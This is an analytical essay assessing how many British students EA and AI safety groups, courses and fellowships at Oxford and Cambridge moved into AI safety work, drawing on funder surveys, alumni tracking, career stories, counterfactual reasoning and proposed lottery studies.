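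Comparing participants with applicants who only just missed a place, as BlueDot could have done, would help here too. JamesH says ARENA has made this comparison and found that attending affected what happened to people near the borderline. ARENA hasn't published the comparison, and JamesH thought the effect might come from having ARENA on one's CV rather than from learning anything there. ERA could do something similar with the people it interviews and turns down, as could OAISI for ARBOx, which has more qualified applicants than places.

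An effect of this kind might help the participants more than the field. If ARBOx gets someone into a fellowship with a fixed number of places, another applicant misses out, and AI safety gains only the difference between what the two would contribute. The gain is larger if the place would otherwise have stayed empty, or if the applicant who missed out finds another way into the field.

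## What people in the field say influenced them

In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy, the main funder of the student groups, asked people who were already working on the problems it cared about, or who seemed likely to, what had influenced them most. Asking people this can also reveal influences outside a particular programme, which the programme can rarely find by looking up where its alumni work.

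Both surveys include fields other than AI safety and countries other than Britain. The 2020 respondents worked in, or were considering, fields that the funder's staff thought important for the long-term future, including AI, biosecurity and building the EA movement. About 15 per cent had a clear interest in two or more fields (Rose 2021, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*). Many others were young and undecided, and Rose wasn't sure that all of them would end up working on long-term risks.

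### How the 2020 survey chose and scored people

Eli Rose ran the survey with Claire Zabel, who led the funder's grants for building the EA community. They asked well-connected advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people whose careers seemed likely to do a great deal of good, and did not accept volunteers. As a rough test, an adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than have the person permanently kept out of the field.

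Rose wanted people whose promise had become clear since mid-2017, so that their answers would describe fairly recent programmes. They also had to know enough about EA not to find the questions strange. Rose expected to have missed many good people whom neither the funder nor its advisers knew. Some of the advisers worked for organisations that the survey asked about, which could have affected whom they recommended.

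Of the 242 people invited to take Rose's survey, 217 replied, or about 90 per cent. That is a remarkably high rate for a form that took most of them around three hours, even with a $200 payment for finishing it. The survey largely avoids the problem with the 2021 survey of the Cambridge reading course, which missed half the participants. But a high response rate can't correct any bias in who was invited.

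Respondents rated how much each of 34 influences, including 80,000 Hours, Nick Bostrom's writing and local EA groups, had helped or hindered them in doing good. Rose converted their answers into "impact points". An influence got one point if it had slightly helped someone, three if it had helped and ten if it had helped a lot, and it lost the same amounts for hindering. Respondents could give the highest rating to at most three influences.

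Rose divided the points among particular groups by reading people's written answers and working out which group they meant. Rose also changed eight of the 155 ratings of groups, for example lowering one because the group hardly featured in the person's story.

Open Philanthropy then gave each respondent a weight, which was its best guess at how much good their career would do. A person with a weight of 50 counted as much as ten people with a weight of 5. The calculation for each group was

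weighted points = the sum, over all respondents, of (respondent's weight × points for that respondent's answer).

Suppose an undergraduate with a weight of 5 said EA Oxford had helped a lot, and a researcher with a weight of 50 said it had helped. The undergraduate's answer would add 10 points to EA Oxford's unweighted score, and the researcher's would add 3. In the weighted score, those points are multiplied by each person's weight, so the undergraduate's answer would add 50 and the researcher's 150.

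One adviser weighted all 217 people, many of whom the adviser didn't know, and other advisers entered different numbers where they disagreed. Rose described the exercise as "weird and risky" and stressed that the weights were guesses. A few people had much larger weights than everyone else, so the weighted results depend heavily on their careers. The main results changed little when Rose left out the lowest-weighted 30 per cent, but that doesn't test whether the advisers were right about the people with the highest weights.

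### Four universities and half the credit

Respondents mentioned 66 groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received about half of all points. Open Philanthropy included all four of Harvard's groups in that share.

| Groups | Share of all groups' points, unweighted | Share, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |
| Groups at the top 15 universities | 56% | 61% |
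| All university groups | 64% | 76% |

These percentages are shares of the credit that respondents gave to groups, and they can't be converted into numbers of recruits. A group could earn ten points by helping one person a lot or ten people slightly. The percentages also exclude credit given to anything other than groups. Local EA groups together counted as one of the 34 influences, and no influence received more than a tenth of the weighted points, so the groups at these four universities received roughly 5 per cent of the total at most.

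The groups were probably more important than that suggests. Before showing people the list, Rose had also asked them to name the four things in their lives that had most increased the good they could do. They could name anything, and they named EA groups more often than anything else among the 34. When people answered from the list, groups ranked only fourth or seventh, depending on the measure.

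The unprompted answers are more convincing here. People who see an organisation they like on a list may give it too much credit, and Rose suspected that they sometimes answered whether they liked an organisation rather than whether it had helped. Open Philanthropy, the funder running the survey, could see who had said what. It came first or second among the influences when respondents chose from the list, but 13th or 15th when they answered unprompted. Rose recommended mostly ignoring its high ranking, partly because respondents may have been crediting it for funding other things on the list. Politeness can't easily explain why groups did better on the open question.

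Some respondents had run or founded the groups they credited. A few said that running a group had drawn them further into EA. This effect is one reason organisers give students things to do, but it benefits few people. An ordinary member who came to dinner once a week might have got much less from the same group.

The groups at these four universities were also older than many of the others. EA groups at some leading universities didn't start until 2016 or later. Rose thought that most of the influence in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018, so a group founded in 2017 had little time to affect anyone. The groups' age may also help explain why the four universities' share rises from 44 to 53 per cent with weighting. The advisers tended to give higher weights to people who had been in the field longer, and those people could only have belonged to a group that existed when they were students.

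The typical respondent first heard of EA or related ideas in 2015, at age 20. Rose found that the most common introduction was through a friend, partner or relative, accounting for about a quarter of first encounters. Some people first heard of EA through a group's event, mailing list or stall, but for others a group must have strengthened an existing interest.

All this happened before Cambridge's reading course began in 2021 and before either university had its present AI safety group. So the 2020 survey is evidence about the earlier years of EA Oxford and EA Cambridge, when the groups discussed several causes and relied mostly on friendship, books and argument.

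### Where the respondents had studied

Oxford and Cambridge each awarded about 8 per cent of the respondents' undergraduate degrees, or around 17 people each if every respondent had one first degree. Some of these graduates may never have attended an EA group, and some of the people EA Oxford influenced were graduate students with first degrees from elsewhere. Many of these students came to Oxford because it had two research institutes concerned with the long-term future.

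The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) accounted for 7 per cent of respondents, although it had about 4,500 undergraduates in 2019, compared with about 12,000 each at Oxford and Cambridge. An MIT undergraduate was therefore about twice as likely to become a respondent as one at Oxford or Cambridge. Open Philanthropy found that Yale's rate was about as high as MIT's, while Harvard's and Stanford's were similar to Oxford's and Cambridge's.

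The four universities whose groups earned the most credit produced respondents at only about half the rate of MIT and Yale, which makes it hard to use the respondents' degrees as evidence that the groups worked. Rose singled out MIT as a place where a group might have had much more influence than it did. Yet MIT was already producing respondents at a higher rate than Oxford, presumably because so many of its students study computing and other technical subjects, and perhaps because more of them lived near people the funder knew. The numbers are small, so a difference of five or six people would change the rates considerably. Oxford might have produced even fewer respondents without its group, but the 8 per cent alone is not evidence of the group's influence.

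The concentration of points is somewhat better evidence. About 61 per cent of respondents had studied at one of the top 15 universities, but groups at those universities received 56 of the 64 percentage points that went to university groups, or nearly 90 per cent. If all university groups had been equally good at helping the students around them, that share should have been closer to 61 per cent. The groups at the top 15 were therefore probably better, larger or older than those elsewhere, though the figures don't show which.

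Rose also noticed that Oxford and Cambridge were much further ahead of other universities in a 2019 general survey of effective altruists than in this one, but didn't know why. The groups there may have been better at producing effective altruists than at producing the people Open Philanthropy most wanted, or Open Philanthropy, an American funder, may have known fewer people in Britain.

### The 2023 survey

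Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023, with 329 respondents. The results came out in 2026 in Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of safety and policy organisations, and people early in their careers who seemed promising. One question asked them to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers.

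The most common influence was a university group, which 82 people (25 per cent) named. The next most common were 80,000 Hours (66 people), EA conferences (38) and the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky (37), an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. Only five people named the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), the Cambridge reading course.

The 82 include people from university groups anywhere in the world, and the published table doesn't separate EA groups from AI safety groups. Asya also warned that staff had found respondents in an ad-hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves. This could easily raise the groups' score, because a fellowship that suggests respondents will tend to name people helped by programmes like its own.

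The funder was also assessing its own grants. Sixty per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Asya's team was funding, and Asya acknowledged that respondents may have had these in mind because they knew who was asking. Asya then used the results to argue that more people should do this kind of work. The team tries to correct for these problems when making its own decisions, but the published percentages are uncorrected.

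Others have since repeated the main result with fewer qualifications. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide to careers in recruiting and training people for the field, puts the figure at "over 60%" and cites it under the heading "Fieldbuilding works". 80,000 Hours isn't neutral about the survey, because it was one of the projects that respondents credited and is one of the funder's grantees. The survey measured what people remembered as important, but a reader could think it measured what would have happened without these projects.

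The survey is still worth taking seriously. Respondents could name only four influences, and a quarter of them included a student club when they could have named a parent, a partner or their own curiosity instead. Even if the true share was 15 per cent, few other things that cost so little would influence as many people.

### Why so few people named the course

The gap between 82 for groups and five for the reading course probably has more to do with when and how people encountered each than with how influential each was.

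Some people who named a group may have been thinking of a version of the course that the group ran. The survey's category covered only the online course, but student groups taught the same material in person, as the Oxford safety group did in 2022. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, joined an AGI Safety Fundamentals reading group at Harvard. He made most of his close friends there, and credits the student club that ran it. He would presumably count towards university groups in a table like this one.

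But this is very unlikely to account for the whole gap. For the two totals to be equal, about 39 of the 82 people would have had to mean the course when they named a group. Many respondents must have left university before the course existed.

Timing matters more. Asya thought the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. The course began only in 2021, and most of its early participants took it in 2022, so they had barely a year to establish themselves before the survey. In 2020, Rose estimated that people took two to four years to come to the advisers' attention after first hearing about EA. On that timetable, hardly anyone the course had introduced to the subject would have been visible by 2023.

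Most early participants weren't new to the subject, however, which also counts against the course. On average, respondents to the summer 2021 survey recalled that they were already more likely than not to pursue a safety career before the course began. Someone like that might have found the course very useful and still, when asked what influenced them, have named whatever first made them care about AI. Ryan Kidd, who directs the research-training programme MATS, completed an early round of the course but doesn't include it among the seven things he says mattered to him, a list that starts with his university EA group in Queensland.

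Groups also had many more chances to influence someone. The two main rounds of the online course had offered about 510 places by the end of 2022, so the five people who named it are about 1 per cent of participants. The 82 who named a university group would also be about 1 per cent of members if groups worldwide had had about 8,000 active members. Nobody knows the real number, but 8,000 is not unreasonable, given that EA Oxford alone collected 2,500 names at one freshers' fair.

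Still, it would be unsurprising if groups had a deeper effect than the course on the people they influenced. A student may spend three years in a group and choose flatmates from it, whereas seven online discussions with strangers are less likely to lead to lasting friendships. Groups also reach people before they have settled on a career. A fair comparison would need to follow similar students who had done only one of the two, and even then EA Cambridge deserves some credit for both, because it started the course.

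People surveyed now would probably give the course more credit. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot Impact has reached have full-time AI safety jobs. Asya also thinks people now more often come across AI safety directly, whereas many who entered the field before 2023 came through EA.

### Six careers

The surveys record only a few ratings or a list of four names for each person. Several people from Oxford and Cambridge have publicly described their careers, and their accounts show how these influences combined.

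Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, is one of the best-known people to have passed through EA Cambridge. He came across EA at 14 through a long Harry Potter fan fiction by Yudkowsky, and before university he met people from the same circles at a summer programme. At Cambridge he made friends through the EA group and began to think that he should perhaps act on these ideas in his career. He still expected to go into finance, and thought AI safety was "kind of weird and vague".

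In his second year, a call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he didn't need to be certain about AI safety before trying it. The call also put him in touch with people who did the work, some of whom he already knew but hadn't thought to ask. He graduated in 2020, when the pandemic made a master's degree unattractive, and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but chose a year of safety internships instead. He describes the first internship as "kind of useless" in terms of impact, but by the end of the year he could see that there were realistic jobs in the field. Anthropic then offered him a job, and there he found that interpretability suited him very well.

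The group clearly helped Nanda, but it is hard to say how much. If he had never joined, he might have made the same friends through the summer programme, or gone to Jane Street. The pandemic may have mattered as much as anything the organisers did.

Catherine Brewer went from EA Oxford to Open Philanthropy through the CERI and GovAI fellowships, a route much closer to what organisers hope for. She guesses that being around people in Oxford who already thought about AI safety made her take it seriously only about six months sooner, but that led to her summer fellowship at CERI.

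Those two remarks could imply very different effects. The group added about six months of work to the field if Brewer would otherwise have followed the same path half a year later, but it could have added decades if missing that summer's fellowship would have sent her into another career. Even Brewer, who was in the best position to judge, said "maybe" about the six months.

James Lester went from Cambridge's EA community to leading the Oxford safety group. He used his ERA fellowship to study whether safety measures might achieve less than expected because they encourage companies to release AI systems more recklessly. According to OAISI, he has also worked at a think tank, an economic consultancy and a trading firm. EA Cambridge seems to have introduced him to AI safety, and the clearest result so far is that he has helped bring other people into contact with the subject.

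The other three careers are described on an earlier committee page, where OAISI's organisers introduced themselves to prospective members. Nick Marsh, a co-founder, took leave from his Oxford degree in computer science and philosophy to work with the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. He moved from a student safety group to a research body, but founders are unusual, and he had already done some interpretability research. OAISI can't have introduced him to AI safety, since he helped to create it, though running it may have brought him useful contacts.

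Rohan Selva-Radov worked on AI safety investments for Macroscopic Ventures, a non-profit grant-maker, while he was a second-year undergraduate and OAISI's president. In his third year he described that work in the past tense. Someone counting alumni in safety jobs might include him one year and leave him out the next, even though he was still studying for the same degree.

Arjun Khandelwal did safety work as a contractor for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, before he helped run OAISI's project evenings as a first-year undergraduate. A reader who saw METR on a list of research bodies that OAISI organisers have worked for would naturally but wrongly assume that the group had led Khandelwal there.

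In four of these six cases, the person was already interested in EA or already doing safety work before joining the group or becoming prominent in it. Lester is the clearest example of an introduction through a student group. Brewer had found 80,000 Hours before university, but friends from the group got her interested in AI safety. These six people aren't a representative sample, but they show why the order of events matters when a group lists its successful members.

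### People who went elsewhere

Few people write about careers they decided against. One exception is a participant in the 2021 reading course who concluded that AI safety was the wrong field, and that account is available only because an organiser quoted it from an anonymous form.

Asya's collection includes one person who did leave for a while. Rachel Weinberg, who had started an EA group at her university, took a semester off to study AI safety, found that she wasn't interested in research and became a web developer. She later founded The Curve, a conference about AI, and now works at the AI Futures Project. A survey during her time as a web developer would have counted her as lost to the field, if it had reached her at all. Asya asked for her story because she had come back, so someone who took the same semester off and stayed in web development would have had no reason to be in the collection.

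People who take years to enter the field can also look like failures at first. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* from someone during his first week at university in 2015. He began safety research only in 2022, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. A follow-up after five years would have found only a student of machine learning.

A reader who commented on Asya's article claimed to have met dozens of people with experience in public health, homelessness or similar work who seemed to feel pressure to move into AI whatever their skills and interests. This is second-hand and may be exaggerated, but the surveys could only have reached such people if they had moved into AI. Another commenter replied that Kairos, which supports AI safety student groups, has worded some decision emails to nudge people towards other options if their strengths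 lie elsewhere. This commenter also knew two doctors from public health who now do exceptional work on AI risk.

Some participants use their training in jobs that make AI more powerful. A commenter who described MATS's alumni as "our alumni" said that those in safety jobs outnumbered those in such jobs by eight to one, so about one in nine of the two groups combined worked on making AI more powerful. MATS recruits internationally and trains people much closer to employment than a student society does, so the ratio wouldn't apply to Oxford or Cambridge. But it shows that a programme can count the people who go elsewhere. An equivalent figure for EA Cambridge or OAISI would be more useful than another list of distinguished alumni.

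### Routes and rates

The surveys and career stories cover only people who went into AI safety. They are good evidence that the route exists. Students have gone from an EA dinner to a summer fellowship and then to a safety job, and many of them think the dinner helped. But these sources can't show how often students who attend a dinner end up in safety work.

In the 2023 survey, 25 per cent of people in or near the field credited a university group. An organiser deciding whether to run a group wants to know the share of members who enter the field because of it, which could be far smaller. The survey result would be the same whether groups had worked closely with 2,000 students in all or with 20,000, but the 82 people who named a group would be 4 per cent of the smaller total and 0.4 per cent of the larger.

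The field's small size also explains how the 2023 survey can be consistent with CEA's 2020 review, which found a strong effect on only about 2 per cent of the group members it surveyed. Groups could supply a large part of a tiny field even if they changed very few of their members' careers. If they had 4,000 members and strongly affected 2 per cent of them, that would be 80 people, almost exactly the number in the survey who named a group.

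Even with the correct rate, we wouldn't know how many members would have entered the field anyway. Medical researchers studying a rare disease have a similar problem, since following thousands of healthy people until a few fall ill takes years. They often start with patients, find similar people without the disease, and ask both groups about their past. Open Philanthropy could have done something like this by also surveying graduates of the same universities, with similar degrees and marks, who had gone into other work.

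Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 40 per cent of people in the field had attended a group at university, compared with 10 per cent of similar graduates outside it. The odds of having attended would be 40 to 60 in the field and 10 to 90 outside it, and the ratio between them is

(40 ÷ 60) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) = 6.

If 40 per cent of the graduates outside the field had also attended a group, the ratio would be 1, and attendance wouldn't help predict who ended up in AI safety. Even a ratio of 6 wouldn't prove that groups led people into the field, because students who already worry about AI are more likely both to join a group and to enter the field. Nanda, for example, would have raised the ratio even though he had known about EA since he was 14. But a ratio close to 1 would be evidence against the groups' influence, and the existing surveys can't rule it out.

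People may also misjudge how much a group influenced them. Rose pointed out that they may remember their younger selves as already holding their current views, or may want others to think they were always sympathetic to EA. Either would lead them to give groups too little credit. Others enjoy telling a story in which one conversation changed their life, and give groups too much credit. It is hard to know which error is more common, and people always have to guess to some extent what they would have done without a group.

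Least is known about the people whom the groups put off. Rose described the 2020 results as "primarily data about success stories". Negative ratings made up less than a tenth of the points for all but a few influences, but anyone who had found EA unbearable was unlikely to be among the 242 people Open Philanthropy invited. 80,000 Hours concedes that people who don't get involved are hard to survey, and thinks it is pretty rare for someone to give up on AI safety after one bad impression. That may well be true, but a clever mathematician who never came back after a bad first meeting would not have been invited to take the survey.

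## How many British students were moved

No published count of the British students these groups moved into AI safety work has turned up, though CEA's grant records or EA Oxford's own files may contain one. The closest evidence is the search for what became of everyone offered a place on the 2022 alignment course. It covers only one round and doesn't identify which students were British, but it allows a rough estimate.

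### An estimate for the 2022 course

The estimate multiplies four numbers:

participants × share who were British students × share who newly entered safety work × share of those who wouldn't have entered otherwise.

BlueDot Impact has published all of these except the British share. Leaving that out for the moment gives

342 × (105 ÷ 342) × (20 ÷ 105) = 20 people worldwide.

The 342 and the 105 cancel out, so the estimate depends only on the 20 people credited to the course and the share of them who were British students. For illustration, the course would have moved five British students if that share were a quarter, and ten if it were half.

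The evidence on what share of participants were British students is weak. Fewer than half of the summer 2021 participants lived in Britain, and some of those weren't students. *EA Survey 2022*, which covers the movement worldwide, found that the United States and Britain were the two most common countries of residence. Half is therefore probably too high for an online course that anyone could apply to, and a quarter is more believable.

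The figure of 20 is also uncertain. It could be as low as 11, or as high as 37 if it includes some of the people who already planned safety careers.

| People the course moved, worldwide | If a quarter were British students | If half were |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | About 3 | 5 or 6 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 37 | About 9 | 18 or 19 |

The table is based on the assumption that the course was as likely to change a British student's career as anyone else's. A student in Cambridge already had friends, talks and an EA group to lead them to AI safety, so the course may have mattered less to them than to someone in a city with none of these. The numbers are also small enough for chance to matter. Even if exactly a quarter of participants were British students, a random sample of 20 participants could easily include as few as two British students or as many as nine.

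*Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned from Arb Research, provides an outside check on BlueDot's figure. The camp puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. Arb surveyed participants, looked up what 101 of them had done before and after the camp, and judged whether those who did more safety research would have done so anyway. It concluded that 5 to 10 per cent of participants plausibly become safety researchers. The same rate among 342 people would give 17 to 34, so BlueDot's 20 is at least an ordinary result for this kind of programme. But both figures rest on assessors' guesses about what people would otherwise have done, and could be wrong in the same direction.

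The course was only one route, and the EA groups had been recruiting for years before it began. CEA's figures for its best campus groups, divided by three as before, imply that each group led about three extra people a year into careers across all EA causes. At that rate, groups at two universities would account for 60 people over ten years, or 20 in AI safety if a third chose it. The division by three, the ten years and the third are all guesses, and CEA was describing its best groups while advertising for organisers. Still, it is hard to reach a total of hundreds of British students from any of these figures.

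### Everyone who passed through

A looser count includes anyone who took part in a group's programme and now works in AI safety, whatever the reason. For the 2022 course, that is all 105 new entrants instead of the 20. If a quarter of them were British, the count would be about 26 students, and if half were, it would be about 52. These shares are again illustrations.

Very few of these people can be identified by name. Neel Nanda and Catherine Brewer came through the EA groups, and Nick Marsh helped to found OAISI. ERA lists its alumni, but many of them never studied in Britain. A fair guess is that all the Oxford and Cambridge programmes together moved several dozen British students into AI safety work, though the true number could plausibly be above a hundred.

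The looser count is larger and easier to check, since it needs only a list of participants and their jobs. It also includes people like Arjun Khandelwal, who had done safety work before he helped run OAISI's project evenings.

### One person, several claims

Suppose a student first takes AI risk seriously at an EA Cambridge dinner, then completes the reading course, speaks to a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours and wins an ERA fellowship. A year later they have a job in AI governance. The group, the course, the careers service and the fellowship can each truthfully list this person as an alumnus, so adding up the four lists would count one person four times.

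Asking each organisation to report only its counterfactual effect doesn't solve the problem. If the student would have given up without any one of the four organisations, each can correctly report one student moved, and the total is four students instead of one. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives the example of Victoria, who hears about effective altruism only because of Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income. She then gives $1 million to animal charities that she finds only through a charity evaluator. Victoria, the pledge organisation and the evaluator are each necessary for the donation.

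The opposite can happen too. If any one of the four would have been enough to bring the student into the field, removing just one of them, such as the dinner, changes nothing. Each organisation then had no counterfactual effect, even though the student would be doing something else if none of the four had existed.

Estimating how many British students the groups moved requires counting each person once and asking what would have happened without any of the groups. A funder deciding whether to keep paying for one programme should instead ask what would happen without that programme. The totals can differ a great deal, so a published figure is hard to use unless its publisher says which comparison it is based on.

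Several organisations could count the same person. 80,000 Hours, EA Oxford, the CERI fellowship and GovAI could all count Brewer. ERA and GovAI could both count Claire, who called her ERA fellowship a turning point and then led work on an international report on AI safety at GovAI.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that 139 of the 647 people in its dataset, or 21.5 per cent, had done at least one other fellowship. Among ERA fellows, 25 out of 84, or about 30 per cent, had done another, 17 of them after ERA. The analysis also found 13 direct moves between ERA and GovAI. It relied on what people posted on LinkedIn, where they may leave out less prestigious programmes, and it didn't try to cover student groups or reading courses. The overlap between those and the fellowships is probably greater than the overlap among the fellowships themselves.

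80,000 Hours has said it rarely claims more than 30 per cent of the credit for a career change, and usually assumes the person would have made the same change anyway six months to four years later. If every organisation discounted its figures this way, the totals would be much less inflated. BlueDot, by contrast, counts each of its 20 people in full.

### Whether student groups suit the field

In 2022, when several EA groups were considering becoming AI safety groups, one critic argued that student communities were the wrong way to bring people into the field. The critic said that a community is hard to sustain around a cause in which fewer than 1 per cent of members will find jobs, and that most of the organisers' work is wasted. Anthropic and Redwood had recently received about 100 applications for every technical post. The critic thought organisers who cared most about AI should leave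 their groups and recruit for the field directly.

The alumni records look much better than that. Nearly a third of the 2022 course participants who weren't already in the field had entered it two years later. But they had filled in an application form about AI safety and won a place, whereas the critic was talking about ordinary members. One per cent of the 2,500 people who once signed up at EA Oxford's freshers' stall would be 25 people. That might be a good result for the field, even with the other 99 per cent in other jobs. Whether it counts as waste depends partly on what those other members got out of the group.

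A defender replied that the companies' advertisements listed hardly any firm requirements, so many of the applicants were probably unqualified. General AI clubs do well although good AI jobs are hard to get, and a safety club could too. The defender's group at Georgia Tech had more than 35 people on the Cambridge reading course. The critic wasn't persuaded that this needed a club, and suggested that organisers send students to the online course and shared workshops instead. That would save a lot of work, but students would lose the friendships that Nanda and Brewer seem to have valued most.

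*AI Safety University Groups*, also from 2022, argued for expansion. It listed 16 known groups with substantial AI safety activities, compared with more than 80 EA university groups, and included Oxford and Cambridge among nine that had run the reading course that term. It also argued that research talent is very unequal, and claimed that the most influential machine-learning researchers have about a thousand times as many highly influential citations. If that is even roughly true of safety research, a group that brings in one exceptional person could do more good than one that brings in 20 ordinary people, and a headcount would rank the two groups in the wrong order. A headcount is still useful because an organiser can't know in advance which member will be exceptional.

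AI Safety Seeding Initiative's more recent *Help us launch AI safety university groups* goes further, calling university groups "among the most reliable producers of AI safety talent" and reporting that top students commonly go from vague interest to a full-time job in 6 to 12 months. It cites the 2023 survey, which can show that groups are an important source of people but can't show how reliably they produce them.

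Ryan Kidd of MATS has reported that AI safety student groups ranked sixth among MATS's main sources of applicants in one application round, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, the website LessWrong and 80,000 Hours, in that order. Applicants were presumably saying how they had heard about MATS rather than what had shaped their careers, and some of the personal recommendations may have come from friends in a student group. But the ranking is a reason not to assume that student groups supply most of the people who reach the best training programmes.

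*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* advises groups to favour graduate students and skilled researchers who could do useful work within two or three years, and to run selective training, because its author expects advanced AI soon. This would probably raise the share of members who go into safety work. It might also lower the share who do so because of the group, since a doctoral student in machine learning who joins a safety reading group is often already close to choosing safety work.

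### A disappointed founder in British Columbia

The University of British Columbia, in Vancouver, provides a comparison because it has few of Oxford's or Cambridge's advantages. Two final-year students, Lucy and Josh, founded an AI safety group there in 2024 and described its first year in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. They had hoped to get one to three students excited about the subject. About 50 people took part in their programmes, and more than 150 joined the group's online chat.

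Josh had started the group partly because of the multiplier argument. He thought students put so little thought into their careers that hearing strong arguments about AI risk might change many of their plans. To test this, the group asked participants in its introductory course how strongly they agreed, on a five-point scale, that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 3.41 among the 22 people who answered in the first session and 3.69 among the 16 who answered in the seventh. The median was 3.5 both times.

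Even that small rise may only reflect a few lukewarm people dropping out. If the 16 were all among the original 22 and none of them had changed their minds, the average would still have risen to 3.69, provided the six who were missing had averaged about 2.7 at the start. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can match the first set to the second.

When the founders, Lucy and Josh, wrote their account, about seven of the 50 former participants, or roughly 14 per cent, were working in AI safety. They guessed that the group had helped lead some of the seven to that work. Josh had expected more members to be pursuing such careers, and the founders concluded that organising a group "doesn't reliably change students' career plans" (Lucy and Josh). Yet one of their original goals was for at least four people to be working on AI safety because of the group within two years. If four of the seven were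 doing so because of the group, it met that goal, and Josh was disappointed only because attendance had raised his hopes.

He suggested several reasons for the shortfall. Paid jobs looked scarce and competitive, the university had no professors interested in the subject, and there were no sizeable safety organisations nearby. Some students needed a secure income. The group had also welcomed people worried about bias and deepfakes, who soon outnumbered those worried about extinction. When the organisers offered a short research project during a holiday, a few people expressed interest but nobody did one.

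One would expect a higher rate at Oxford and Cambridge than in Vancouver, because students there have institutes, paid fellowships and older friends with safety jobs nearby. At the Vancouver rate, about nine of the 65 people who signed up for the Oxford group's reading course in 2022 would have entered the field, and fewer than nine would have done so because of the group. A good local job market might raise the total without much raising the number who entered because of the group, since it also helps people who would have entered without it.

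### Recruits who advance AI

Some students who learn about AI safety go on to make AI systems more capable. *AI Safety University Groups* warned that badly run groups might increase interest in building advanced AI quickly. Organisers have also described people who couldn't find a safety job, or didn't want one, and took a job in AI capabilities instead.

An organiser who had helped set up the safety group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology guessed that university safety groups add one unit of capabilities research for every 10 to 50 units of safety research, with 20 as the best single guess. Another person in the discussion expected a ratio worse than one to ten. Nobody had data, and the organiser didn't much trust the numbers. For more advanced programmes, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gives a quick estimate that 4.5 per cent of fellows work at leading AI companies outside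 the safety teams and about 80 per cent work in safety, a ratio of about one to 18. Some of the 4.5 per cent may be lawyers or policy staff who don't help make AI more powerful.

After the 2022 course, 105 people entered safety work. If one other person entered capabilities work for every 20 of them, that would be about five people besides the 105, and one for every ten would be about ten. If a quarter of the people in capabilities work were British students, that would be one to three students. BlueDot's study didn't report the people who entered capabilities work.

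Whether the capabilities researchers should be subtracted from the total is a separate question. The organiser thought safety groups mostly attract students who are already interested in AI, many of whom would have gone into the industry anyway. They also suspected that a programme could do good overall even if it produced more than ten ordinary capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, because so many people were already rushing to build advanced AI that a few more would make little difference. That allowance is very generous, and it would be hard to defend if one of the ten turned out to be exceptional, as defenders of the groups hope some of the safety researchers will.

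### Applicants who lose their places

A recruit may also displace another applicant, as ARBOx's alumni might. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 round, put about 600 people through to the final stage, made about 120 offers and kept a ranked waiting list. Someone who stays on that list because a student group's member got in may take a place elsewhere and displace a third person. This can continue until someone leaves the field or an organisation creates an extra place.

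So the estimate needs another step:

net new people = people moved × (1 − share whose arrival pushed someone else out of the field).

If half of the 20 people credited to the 2022 course had displaced someone else, the course would have added ten people to AI safety worldwide. Counting a quarter of them as British students gives two or three. The one-half figure is invented. The British students would still have changed careers, but AI safety would have gained far fewer people than the headcount.

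How often recruits displace other candidates depends on what limits the field. If organisations have money for a fixed number of posts and plenty of good candidates, recruiting changes who gets the jobs more than how many jobs there are. If they leave posts empty because too few applicants are good enough, a well-prepared recruit adds to the number of people working in the field. Even the critic of student groups believed that Anthropic and Redwood would have hired more people had the applicants been better. Some recruits also create jobs, as Marius Hobbhahn did by founding Apollo Research.

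Alumni's reasons for valuing a programme hint at which effect is stronger. In a 2025 survey, 32 MATS alumni said the programme had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that a mentor had given them a reference. Skills make a person more useful to the field. A better CV and a reference mostly help one candidate beat another, although they can also help an employer choose the right one. The 123 respondents chose to take part and were probably among the more successful alumni, so the balance could differ for the rest.

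### A study that could settle it

The most convincing study would use a lottery. An oversubscribed course would accept its strongest applicants, reject those who clearly weren't ready, and draw lots among the rest. The winners and losers would be alike on average, so any later difference in how many worked in AI safety would be due to the course. If organisers won't draw lots, they can rank applicants, as MATS already does, keep the scores, and compare people just above and just below the cut-off.

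The study would have to be large. Leaving out the 18 people who were already in the field, BlueDot's estimate of 20 amounts to raising the share who enter safety work from about 26 to about 32 per cent. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

7.84 × [(0.26 × 0.74) + (0.32 × 0.68)] ÷ (0.32 − 0.26)² ≈ 890 people.

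Even if staff had looked up all 108 applicants rejected in the 2022 round, the margin of error on the difference would have been about ten percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish a six-point effect from none. The comparison would still have been worth making because it could have ruled out a very large effect. BlueDot now teaches thousands of people a year and could combine several rounds. ARBOx takes so few people at a time that it would have to pool its results with similar bootcamps.

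Student groups can't turn people away from a dinner, but they could draw lots for one-to-one talks, because organisers never have time to meet everyone who signs up at the freshers' fair. They could then compare how many of those invited and those not invited went into AI safety work. So few students enter the field that detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent would take about 2,300 people in each group, and meeting that many would take organisers many years.

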